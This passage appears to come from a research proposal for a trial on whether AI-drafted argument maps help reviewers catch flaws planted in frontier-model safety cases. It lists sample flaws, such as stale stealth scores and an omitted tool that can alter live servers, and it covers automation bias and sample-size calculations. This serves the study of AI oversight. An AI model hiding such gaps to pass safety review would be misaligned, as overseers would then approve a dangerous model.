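| Gap in reasoning | The premise is about "basic" awareness and the conclusion about "sufficient" awareness | Source documents |
| Misleading evidence | The stealth scores come from an earlier version of the model | Source documents |
| Omission | A tool that can change live servers is missing from the system description | Source documents |
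| Drafting error | "Top human-level stealth" becomes "stealth" | Both maps and the prose version |

Besides flaws found, false alarms and time, researchers should record each reviewer's confidence and final decision to accept or reject the case. They could also label the map as AI-made for half the reviewers in each map group, whether or not AI made it. Comparing the halves would separate the effect of the label from the effect of AI drafting, as in the eye-tracking study.

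A second stage could measure automation bias directly. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) plans a pilot study in which 50 students lock their own review of a paper, then get either AI feedback or the same amount of extra time without it. The equal time matters because anybody might find more on a second look. In a safety-case version, the AI feedback would contain some wrong statements, and researchers would count how often reviewers abandon a correct judgement because of them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites this count as an established measure of automation bias.

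The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose 50% of reviewers find a particular flaw in prose and the researchers want to detect a rise to 65% with a map. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), the number per group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 166

That is about 170 reviewers per group, or 510 in total. There may not be that many people in the world qualified to review a frontier safety case.

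Planting several flaws in each case makes the trial more practical. One person's results are related, since somebody who finds one flaw is more likely to find another. If each reviewer looks for ten flaws and the correlation between those results is 0.2, the number per group falls to:

170 × (1 + 9 × 0.2) ÷ 10 ≈ 48

Testing all three pairs of groups at a stricter significance level would raise the required sample to about 64 people per group, or 192 in total. Safety engineers from other industries could make up most of the sample, with a smaller group of AI specialists to check whether the results carry over to them. The trial would also need more than one safety case, because the ten flaws in a single case might happen to suit one format.

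Lijo's method then gives a way to decide whether any saving is worth it, by dividing the time saved per review by the increase in serious flaws missed per review. Suppose the AI-made map saves 20 hours, but reviewers miss five more serious flaws in every 100 reviews:

20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 hours

The AI-made map would be worthwhile only if a missed flaw took less than 400 hours of work to fix. That might be true of a missing definition, but not of a flaw that lets a dangerous model pass review.
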